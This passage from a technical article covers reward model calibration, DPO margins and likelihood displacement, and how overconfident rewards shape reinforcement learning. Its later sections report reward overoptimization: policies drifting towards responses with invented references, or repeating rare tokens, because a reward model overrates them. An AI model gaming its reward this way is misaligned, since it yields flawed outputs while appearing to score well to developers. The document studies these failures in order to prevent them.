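Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, N is the total number of pairs, stated_b is the mean stated probability in bin b, and observed_b is the share of 1s in that bin.

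The Brier score, from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average of (s − y)², where s is the stated probability of the favoured response and y is 1 if the labeller agrees with the model and 0 otherwise. Log loss is the average of −ln s for pairs where y = 1 and −ln(1 − s) for the others. For a reward model, this is the plain Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs.

ECE measures only calibration, but errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. It is also insensitive to extreme confidence. Raising a stated probability from 0.99 to 0.9999999999 multiplies the odds by about 100 million but changes ECE by at most 0.01. Log loss penalizes extreme confidence heavily when the prediction is wrong. A single wrong pair with a score difference of 22.9, like the one Skywork's smaller model gave on the apples problem, adds as much to the total loss as 33 pairs at even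 odds. A few mislabelled pairs can therefore dominate the log loss. They have less effect on the Brier score, since no pair can add more than 1.

The Brier score and log loss are imperfect measures of calibration because they also depend on how well the model tells pairs apart. Neither reaches zero when labellers disagree, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. If labellers split 75–25 on every pair, the best possible values are 0.188 for the Brier score and 0.562 for log loss.

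### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has scored 1,000 held-out pairs, and its predicted probabilities fall into three groups. The last two columns show the effect of dividing every score difference by 2.

| Pairs | Stated | Observed | Gap | Stated after dividing by 2 | Gap after dividing by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
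| 300 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The original ECE is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.083. Nearly all of it comes from the 600 pairs on which the model is most confident.

Halving a score difference replaces the odds with their square root. For the most confident group, the model's odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 0.81, which is close to the observed 0.80. ECE falls to about 0.026, and accuracy stays at 68.2%.

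The next table adds a hypothetical model that favours the same responses but gives every one of them a probability of 0.682.

| | Original | Divided by 2 | Always 0.682 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| ECE | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.218 | 0.209 | 0.217 |
| Log loss | 0.656 | 0.607 | 0.625 |

The constant model has a perfect ECE but can't distinguish a clear pair from a close one. Its Brier score and log loss are worse than those of the rescaled model, so a developer should report at least one of these alongside ECE.

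Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn about this weakness of binned measures. They study process reward models, which score partial solutions to a problem. People often read these scores as the chance of reaching the right answer. After recalibration, one model had an ECE of 0.4% on a small Llama model's solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. But the Llama model solved only 0.4% of these problems, so always predicting failure would have given about the same ECE.

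### Fitting the temperature

The number 2 in the example is a temperature. To fit one, a developer searches for the value T that minimizes the average of

ln(1 + e^(−m/T))

over held-out pairs, where m is the margin. The scores are already available, so the search takes seconds and requires no further training. In the example, the best value is about 1.95. A temperature above 1 corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. The search has a finite positive answer only if the mean margin is positive and the model ranks at least one pair wrongly. If it ranks every pair correctly, a smaller temperature always lowers the loss.

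Log loss is a better objective than ECE for the temperature search, because ECE can jump when a small change in temperature moves pairs from one bin to another.

### What one temperature cannot repair

Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong ranking. If labellers choose the response the reward model scores higher in only 40% of some group of pairs, no positive temperature can bring the model's predicted probability for that response below 50%.

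Temperature scaling also applies the same correction at every level of confidence. In the example, the three groups need temperatures of about 1.3, 1.6 and 2.1, so no single temperature fits all three. Training with a margin term creates the same problem. More flexible corrections include Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept, and isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases. These methods need more held-out pairs because there is more to estimate.

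A correction based only on score differences cannot distinguish between two kinds of pairs that have the same difference. Suppose half of the pairs are chats and half are mathematics problems, and every score difference is 2, which gives a stated probability of 0.88. Labellers choose the favoured response in 70% of the chats, and the favoured answer is right in 98% of the mathematics problems. The average is 84%, and a temperature of 1.21 lowers the stated probability to 0.84. ECE over all pairs is then zero, but the model is 14 points overconfident on chats and 14 points underconfident on mathematics. To calibrate both, the developer would need a temperature of 2.4 for the chats and 0.5 for the mathematics.

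Park and colleagues found this kind of failure in process reward models. They collected partial solutions from six language models, had each model complete them many times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. A leading process reward model usually overestimated the chance of success. Its ECE was 28% for the small Llama model on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 51% for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the harder AIME problems.

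Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning (which replaces each predicted probability with the frequency observed in its bin) often helped when the errors all went in the same direction, as they did for weak language models. These methods typically failed on AIME. Park and colleagues instead retrained the reward model's final layer on the measured success rates, so that the correction could depend on the question and the reasoning so far. This lowered the two errors to 9% and 7%. The experiment did not involve preference pairs, but a temperature fitted on old responses can fail in the same way when a policy starts to generate new ones.

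### Mistakes that distort the measurement

Because preference datasets store the chosen response first, a developer can easily make the mistake of binning pairs by the predicted probability of the chosen response. The observed frequency is then 100% in every bin, because the chosen response is by definition the one the labeller picked. This makes every model look underconfident, including the overconfident model in the example, which would appear to have an ECE of 0.377.

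Always putting the chosen response first doesn't affect fitting a temperature, because the loss already uses the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. But it ruins Platt scaling, because a large enough intercept gives every chosen response a probability near 1 and makes any model look perfectly calibrated. Using the response the model favours avoids this problem, as does putting the two responses in random order.

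Small bins also cause error. With 50 pairs in a bin and a true frequency of 80%, the observed frequency has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. ECE uses absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling. With the group sizes in the example, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.020 on average. The 0.026 that remains after rescaling is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, whereas the original 0.083 is strong evidence. With ten bins of 100 pairs and an accuracy around 70%, chance alone would produce an average ECE of nearly 0.04.

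A developer can measure this effect by drawing artificial labels from the model's predicted probabilities, computing ECE, and repeating this several hundred times. The real ECE indicates miscalibration only if it is larger than nearly all of the simulated ones. Using bins with equal numbers of pairs also helps, since with equal-width bins most of an overconfident model's predictions can fall in the top bin, leaving the others almost empty.

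Developers should also test the correction on pairs they did not use to fit it. A single temperature fitted on 1,000 pairs can't overfit much, but histogram binning always has an ECE of zero when tested in the same bins on the pairs used to fit it.

Benchmarks with nearly certain labels may give the most misleading results. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to have objectively right answers. For factual questions, they kept a label only if two language models independently agreed on it. They used programs to check whether responses followed exact instructions and verified every mathematics item by hand. The benchmark is therefore a good test of accuracy but a poor guide to how often people will disagree.

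Suppose a reward model's score differences are 1.10, a predicted probability of 75%, on chats where labellers split 75 to 25. The model is calibrated on those chats. If its score differences are the same on a benchmark but it scores the right answer higher 95% of the time, it looks 20 points underconfident there. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.37 corrects this, but it also raises the predicted probability on the chats from 75% to 95%.

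### Anthropic's calibration plot

The calibration plot that Bai and colleagues published in 2022 is good evidence that ordinary reward model training can produce accurate probabilities. They plotted accuracy against the score difference and compared it with the model's predicted probability. For this test they held out about 49,000 of their 140,000 comparisons (35% instead of the usual 5%), enough to make chance variation small.

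The reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated. A model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident, meaning its score differences were a little too small.

The conditions favoured good calibration, because Bai and colleagues typically trained for a single pass over the data, which limits memorization, and the test pairs came from the same crowdworkers and language models as the training pairs. Their dataset excluded the weakest preferences, so a model calibrated on it would probably be overconfident on data that included them.

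They trusted the probabilities only within the range of scores they had tested, and reported that calibration got worse at higher scores. When they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggested that this happened because good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores.

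A calibrated model should also be less accurate on pairs with similar scores, so the fall in accuracy doesn't prove miscalibration. A clearer test would compare pairs with the same score difference but different average scores. Bai and colleagues had another reason to distrust high scores. Policies trained against one reward model eventually scored lower on a second trained on different data. The team attributed the problem to a lack of high-scoring responses in the training data, so they collected new comparisons from their latest policies.

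The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of responses from the initial language model, 70% on responses that an earlier reward model had selected from several samples, and 67% on responses from policies trained by reinforcement learning. A temperature fitted on the initial responses may therefore give predicted probabilities that are too high for later responses, unless the score differences shrink along with the accuracy.

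### Calibration and accuracy on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues measured calibration for all the models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard that had been trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. It gives response i a probability of being the best of the four:

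P(i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

They put all four probabilities for every prompt into ten bins of equal width and computed ECE. The formula in their appendix leaves out the exponential and divides the raw scores by their sum. For the two scores that Skywork's larger model gave on the apples problem, 0.56 and −8.5, it would give "probabilities" of −0.07 and 1.07, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

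The link they found between lower calibration error and higher accuracy was strongest for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and staying on topic.

The link between accuracy and calibration may arise partly because more accurate models make fewer errors. If several models all assign a probability near 1 to their top-ranked answer, each is overconfident by roughly its error rate. The more accurate models then have lower calibration errors, even if none of them assigns lower probabilities when it is wrong. The link is therefore weak evidence that accurate models estimate their own uncertainty better.

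Pooling the four probabilities also makes errors look smaller. Suppose a model gives its top-ranked response a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, and the top-ranked response is right 75% of the time. The model is overconfident by 22 percentage points, but its ECE is only 0.11, because three quarters of the pooled probabilities belong to the other responses. A model that gave all four responses a probability of 0.25 would have an ECE of zero.

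These results don't establish how well calibrated the models are on pairs. Thies and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated for picking the best option but not for comparing pairs, and vice versa. They recommend testing pairs first and treat an ECE above 0.1 as a sign of clear miscalibration.

In a separate experiment on people's rankings of films and political parties, the researchers trained one classifier for each pair of items. These classifiers were well calibrated on pairs, but calibration became poor when they converted the classifiers' probabilities into one score per item. The datasets were small (602 and 170 rankings), but the result is relevant because a reward model also has to represent all comparisons with one score per response.

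### Two low errors that measure different things

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 chatbot responses, using the user's next message as a sign of satisfaction. The model predicts which of four satisfaction levels a response would reach, and its score is the expected level, between 1 and 4. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 3, and the sigmoid of the difference was not meant to be a probability. On the normal comparisons in RM-Bench, about half of the pairs had a difference above 0.2, which corresponds to a sigmoid above 0.55, and the model ranked 87% of these pairs correctly.

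To convert scores to probabilities, Peng and colleagues fitted a slope and an intercept on half of the pairs, then measured ECE on the other half. The error was 2.76% for their model and 8.81% for ArmoRM. They do not say how they ordered the responses in each pair. If they had always put the chosen response first, the fitted intercept should have brought both errors close to zero, so ArmoRM's result suggests that they avoided this mistake. After rescaling, their model's scores follow accuracy more closely than ArmoRM's do. The comparison doesn't show whether either model was overconfident before rescaling, because the fit removes most overconfidence.

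*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the ratings into bad (1–3), normal (4–6) and good (7–9), and compared the predictions with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. For 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench, the error was 26.72% before training and 10.62% after training on preference pairs. It fell to 5.18% when training also taught the model to put its probability in the range that matched each response's quality label.

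The drop to 5.18% is partly expected, since the extra training targeted the same three groups that the test used. On ordinary RewardBench pairs, the model with this extra training was slightly less accurate than the one trained without quality labels (88.9% against 91.3%), so better calibration on the quality of single responses did not improve ranking.

| | Peng and colleagues | *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* |
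|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts in the test | Which of two responses is better | Whether a response is bad, normal or good |
| Test data | RM-Bench, normal comparisons | RewardBench |
| Rescaling before the test | Slope and intercept fitted on half of the pairs | None reported |
| Calibration error | 2.76% | 10.62%, or 5.18% with quality labels |

The difference between 2.76% and 5.18% therefore doesn't show which model is better calibrated. To compare them, a developer would have to test both on the same labelled pairs, either with the same kind of rescaling or with none.

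The ordinal model also needs a rule for ties before such a test. Its training formula counts a preference only when one response's rating is strictly higher. If the model gives two responses a rating of 7 with probability 1, the formula gives each response zero probability of being better. Splitting the probability of a tie equally between the two responses would make their probabilities add up to 1.

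### What the ties test adds

The ties test in RewardBench 2 uses prompts with several equally good answers. Malik and colleagues judge both how a reward model orders the answers and the size of the gaps between their rewards, and combine the two results into a weighted score.

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model gives red 5.0, green 4.4, violet 3.9 and brown 3.5. The model correctly ranks brown last, but the gaps are wrong because violet is only 0.4 above brown and 1.1 below red, another correct answer. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward from switching from violet to red than from correcting brown to violet. Malik and colleagues want to prevent this because it would reduce the variety of correct answers more than it would improve correctness.

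Results on this test vary widely with the starting model and the training data. For reward models built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best scores were 62.4 with the Tulu data, 56.0 with the Skywork data and 87.6 with both. For those built on an eight-billion-parameter Tulu model, the best scores were 56.1 and 57.5 with the individual datasets and 60.6 with both. With 102 prompts, each score has a sampling error of up to five points, so chance could explain the gain for Tulu but not the gain for Qwen.

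The test can't detect overconfidence, but a developer can by looking at the model's probabilities on the same prompts. If labellers have no favourite among the correct answers, the probability the model gives one correct answer against another should be close to 0.5. In the example, the model gives red a probability of 0.75 against violet. If all its scores were three times as large, that probability would be 0.96.

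### The confidence a chatbot expresses

A reward model is calibrated when its predicted probability that a labeller will prefer one response to another matches how often labellers do. Thies and colleagues separate this from whether a chatbot's expressed confidence matches how often its answers are right, which is often the subject of calibration research on language models. In that research, answers given with 90% confidence should be correct about 90% of the time.

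A chatbot trained against a well-calibrated reward model can still be poorly calibrated. If labellers prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, a calibrated reward model will correctly predict this preference and reward the chatbot for sounding sure.

Bai and colleagues found errors of this kind when they tested their reward model on comparisons written to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was 86% accurate overall but confidently wrong on three comparisons, each of which paired an honest admission of ignorance with a polished but misleading answer. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The reward model gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270 (it is 538) than to a response that admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The errors may have arisen partly because people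 wrote these responses, while the training data contained only text from language models.

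## The same margin in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The margin logged during training comes instead from the policy's own probabilities and measures how far they have moved since training began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* and tested it on tasks such as summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

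### Deriving the implicit reward

DPO starts from the usual objective of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The policy that maximizes it has a known formula:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible response, so the formula is of little use for finding the policy. But it can be rearranged to give the reward:

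r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley-Terry loss needs only that difference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the formula into the loss and trained the policy on it directly. The first term, β log(π / π₀), is called the implicit reward. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the margin is

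m = β log(π(y_c) / π₀(y_c)) − β log(π(y_r) / π₀(y_r))

and the loss is −log σ(m), as for a reward model. Smoothed labels and margin terms fit into it in the same way.

Before the first update, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. A positive margin means that the chosen response has since become more likely relative to the rejected one, but the policy may still be more likely to write the rejected response. Suppose the starting model was 100 times as likely to write the rejected response. With β = 0.1, a margin of 0.3 means that the odds have moved by a factor of about 20 (e^3) in favour of the chosen response. This pair counts as correct in the log, although the policy is still about five times as likely to write the rejected response.

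### A rising margin and a falling chosen response

The margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected response falls faster. In this example with β = 0.1, two training outcomes have the same margin.

| | Before training | Chosen response rises | Chosen response falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen response | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
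| Probability of the rejected response | 0.40 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Probability of all other responses | 0.20 | 0.394 | 0.798 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.041 | −0.069 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.420 | −0.530 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.489 | 0.489 |

The loss is the same because the chosen response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one in both cases. But in the last column, the policy produces the chosen response half as often as before, and labellers never compared about 80% of its answers.

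Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an extreme case in which a prompt has three possible responses and the data contain two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and one ranking it below. If the starting model is equally likely to write these two responses, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. This is true whether the policy gives each a probability of one half or gives almost all the probability to the third response, which is not in the data.

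### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. Earlier studies had attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training pairs. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The probability still fell, which showed that none of those factors is necessary. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

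| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "No" and "Never" |

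Displacement is harmless when the probability goes to a response with the same meaning, but it can teach the model the opposite of what was intended when the chosen and rejected responses are similar. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its hidden state with a vector for that token. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Because "No" and "Never" are close in meaning, subtracting one vector from the other can remove most of what they share, and the remainder may point towards "Yes".

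For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. They summed these over all tokens of each response, giving a vector C for the chosen response and R for the rejected one, and computed C·R − C·C. They then trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more probability the chosen responses lost, while in the groups with low scores the chosen responses became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier study had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the effect.

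In one experiment, using DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and refusals counted as better. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The loss still decreased as intended, so a developer watching only the margin would have thought the run had succeeded.

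Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop. Adding a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen response also prevented it, but raised refusals less. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher similarity scores, so the filter mostly removed them, while training with the added term kept them. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, so displacement may usually be harmless there.

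Some decline in the probability of chosen responses is to be expected. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on these responses before DPO, so they resemble text that the model would write. The average of log(π / π₀) over the starting model's own responses is never above zero, and it becomes more negative as the policy moves away from that model. In 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates rose at first as held-out chosen responses became less likely, and declined only beyond a certain point. *DPO-Shift* (2025), however, reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell sharply on test data too, and warns that this could harm generalization. A falling chosen probability is therefore a reason to read samples of the policy's answers, since the logs don't record which responses became more likely.

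### Near-certain labels and an unlimited margin

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, first published in 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection, that the pull towards the starting model, which β is supposed to control, disappears when all labellers prefer the same response. If a share p of labellers prefers A, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of ln(p / (1 − p)), just as for a reward model. To reach it, the policy has to change the log odds between the two responses by that margin divided by β. A larger β makes the change smaller when p is below 1. When p is 1, the required change is infinite for every β, so the best policy never writes the rejected response.

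Labels often look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all agree about half the time, and most pairs have only one label, which cannot show disagreement.

According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a separate reward model has some protection when labels are unanimous. The ideal scores for such labels are infinite, but developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. With finite scores, the penalty for moving away from the starting model can still restrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

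The objection is about where training leads if it continues long enough. A run of one or two passes over the data stops at a finite margin, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit the problem. Their experiments used three or four possible responses and no language model. With three responses and one label for each pair, DPO chose the winning response every time after 18,000 training steps, at every penalty strength they tried.

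### A squared loss with a finite target

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one. Let h be the change in the log odds between the chosen and rejected responses, so that DPO's margin is βh. The IPO loss is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Training now lowers h if it exceeds its target. If labellers disagree about a pair, the average loss is lowest at h = (2p − 1) / (2β), which corresponds to a margin of p − 0.5. This target margin rises linearly with agreement, to a maximum of 0.5. The table compares the two methods for isolated pairs with β = 0.1.

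| Share preferring A | DPO margin | Change in log odds | IPO margin | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 11.0 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 22.0 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46.0 | 0.49 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | 0.50 | 5.0 |

The sigmoid therefore can't convert an IPO margin into a probability. At 90% agreement, the sigmoid of the target margin is only 60%. The scale also differs between publications. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the target as 0.5, while the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues sets it at 1, which is equivalent to halving β.

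IPO limits only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO doesn't keep each probability close to its starting value. Both responses can still become less likely, and Razin and colleagues found displacement in their one-token experiments with IPO as well.

The 2024 study compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. They used KL divergence, the average of log(π / π₀) over the policy's own responses, to measure how far each policy had moved. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as this distance grew. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest model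 showed little or no decline.

IPO policies also stayed closer to the starting model at the same β, but this is at least partly because IPO's target is smaller, and it doesn't show that IPO makes better use of a given distance from that model. SLiC's loss also has a finite threshold, but SLiC performed much like DPO. This suggests that a threshold alone isn't enough, and that IPO may have benefited from its penalty on overshooting.

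### When to stop DPO

Zephyr, a chat model from Hugging Face, is the best-known case for continuing to train after apparent overfitting. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. After one pass, the model ranked practically all its training pairs correctly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. Yet their best model had trained for three passes.

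| Training | MT-Bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Followed by one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Followed by three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The AlpacaEval figures are uncertain by about one point, so the gain from the extra passes is probably real. However, GPT-4 graded both tests and had rated the training data, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4's biases. Extra passes made the model worse if it had first trained on the example answers for more than one pass. *PHOENIX* (2024), a German-language model trained with a similar method, used a single pass because its developers considered Zephyr's gains from further passes marginal.

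In the summarization experiments, by contrast, most runs with a small β, which lets the policy move far from the starting model, had their highest win rate after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Their summaries then got worse as the policy kept moving away. The original DPO paper had already reported a slight decline late in training and raised overoptimization as a possible explanation.

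These results are compatible, because perfect training accuracy doesn't measure how far a policy has moved from its starting model. Zephyr may have fitted its training labels while still close enough to that model to benefit from more training. This explanation is untested, because Tunstall and colleagues don't report the distance and the two studies used different models and tasks.

Held-out accuracy and loss may not help much in choosing a checkpoint either. In the 2024 study, neither had a clear relationship with win rate among models of the same size. Likewise, in DPO experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, the most accurate variant did not produce the best policy. Its margins also tracked the rating differences in UltraFeedback less closely than those of the more successful variant, although both sets of margins put the pairs in a similar order. Performance also declined when the researchers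 compared each preference with too many others, which meant more training on the same pairs.

A developer using DPO should therefore save several checkpoints within the first pass, have people or an independent model judge the answers from each, and record the KL divergence. There is no obvious margin at which to stop training, since the win rate can fall while the margin rises.

### What a DPO margin can be compared with

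The margin is β times the change in log odds, so the same policy has a margin of 0.5 if β is 0.1 and 2.5 if β is 0.5. Early in training, an Adam-type optimizer moves the weights by about the same amount whatever β is, so a run with the larger β will tend to show larger margins even though its policy hasn't changed more. Later, both runs approach the same calibrated margin, but the policy has to change much more to reach it with the smaller β. At a margin of 2.20, the odds have changed by a factor of 81 if β is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion if β is 0.1.

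The second factor is less extreme than it looks, because a response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. If the chosen response stays as likely as before and the rejected one has 200 tokens, each of those tokens needs to become only about 10% less likely on average. Small changes per token can therefore produce large margins on long responses.

DPO margins are directly comparable between checkpoints of one run, or between runs with the same β, loss, starting model and evaluation pairs. Dividing the margins by β also allows comparison between runs that differ only in β. DPO margins are not comparable with a reward model's margins, because a reward model's margin is the difference between two responses' scores, while a DPO margin depends on how likely the starting model was to write those responses.

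With the standard DPO loss, a developer can still compare σ(m) with labellers' choices on held-out pairs and fit a temperature. This corrects the probabilities but doesn't change the policy. If the right temperature is 2 for a policy trained with β = 0.1, halving its margins is the same as computing them with β = 0.05. The policy has moved as far from the reference model as it would have with a calibrated reward and half the intended penalty. Changing that requires further training or going back to an earlier checkpoint.

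## What reinforcement learning does with overconfident margins

When a policy trains against a separate reward model, overconfident score differences have an exponential effect on it. The objective is again the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. For any two responses A and B to the same prompt, the best policy π* satisfies

π*(A) / π*(B) = e^((r_A − r_B)/β) · π₀(A) / π₀(B)

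DPO is based on this formula, in which Z(x) cancels. At β = 0.5, a score difference of 1.1 multiplies the starting odds by 9, and a difference of 4 multiplies them by about 3,000.

If the reward model is calibrated, the factor equals the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/β. When 75% of labellers prefer A, their odds are 3 to 1, and β = 0.5 squares them to 9 to 1. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the trained policy writes A nine times as often as B. If an overconfident reward model gives the same pair a difference of 4, the policy writes A about 3,000 times as often as B, although a quarter of labellers prefer B.

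### A larger scale acts as a weaker penalty

Suppose every score is c times too large. With E[r] as the average correct score, the objective is

c · E[r] − β · KL = c · (E[r] − (β/c) · KL)

The c in front doesn't change which policy is best, so multiplying all scores by c is equivalent to dividing β by c.

Uniform overconfidence is therefore easy to correct. A developer can divide the scores by a fitted temperature or multiply β by it. Developers who try several values of β and keep the one that gives the best policy make this correction without measuring calibration. But comparing two reward models at the same β is unfair if one has larger scores, because its policy trains under a weaker penalty relative to the reward.

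Another option is to divide the rewards by their standard deviation, so that a calibrated model and a copy with tripled scores lead to the same policy. This also discards information, because an inaccurate model's score differences should be small, and the division gives them the same spread as an accurate model's.

Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of responses, so the scale of the rewards doesn't affect it. Scale also matters little when the KL penalty is close to zero. Bai and colleagues used β = 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the score. They suspected that they could have dropped it. In such a run, the number of training steps limits how far the policy moves, and it stops far short of the optimum in the formula. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained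 most of their policies with no penalty. They expected rescaling to make almost no difference, because the Adam optimizer adjusts its steps to the usual size of the gradient.

### Errors that rescaling leaves in place

Suppose a response's score is r + u, where r is the correct score and u is an error. If u is the same for every response, it doesn't change the best policy. Otherwise, the error multiplies the best policy's odds of producing A rather than B by e^((u_A − u_B)/β), which shifts the policy towards the responses that the reward model overrates most.

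For example, suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses contains an invented reference. Labellers would find these responses no better than the others, but the reward model scores them 4 points higher. At β = 0.5, about 75% of the optimized policy's responses contain an invented reference. The problem would hardly show up in held-out pairs, because only about one random pair in 500 includes such a response, which adds about 0.001 to the expected calibration error. Doubling β would cut the share of responses with invented references to 5%, but it would also weaken the preference for responses that are actually better. A deserved lead of 1.1 points would multiply a response's odds over the one it leads by 3 instead of 9.

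Such errors are most likely for responses that appear in few training pairs, such as the one in Zhu and colleagues' example that wins its only comparison. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, which are usually scarce in the training data. At Anthropic, some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to their data on harmful requests, for which crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses. These comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few excellent answers. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of those in the data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the usual range.

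Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, distinguishes this problem from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts, but those scores no longer measure what the developer wanted. One of Lambert's examples is a policy that repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise the score.

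Random error alone has a milder effect. Gao and colleagues consider true scores with variance V and independent errors with variance N, both normally distributed. If a response scores s points above average, its true score is then expected to be s · V / (V + N) points above average. Expected true quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, half as fast if the two variances are equal, but it never falls. For it to fall, the errors must depart from these assumptions, for example because extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution or because errors grow as the policy changes.

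### Training on one half, testing with the other

Bai and colleagues looked for exploitable errors by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training reward models on each. They trained policies against a model from the first half and regularly scored the policies' responses with models from the second half. An error specific to the first half's pairs should raise the score from the first model but not the scores from the second half's models.

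They used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained policies of all seven sizes against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set of runs, and against a reward model of the policy's own size in the other. Reward models of all seven sizes from the second half then scored every policy. To give the scores a common zero, they subtracted each reward model's average score on several thousand held-out samples.

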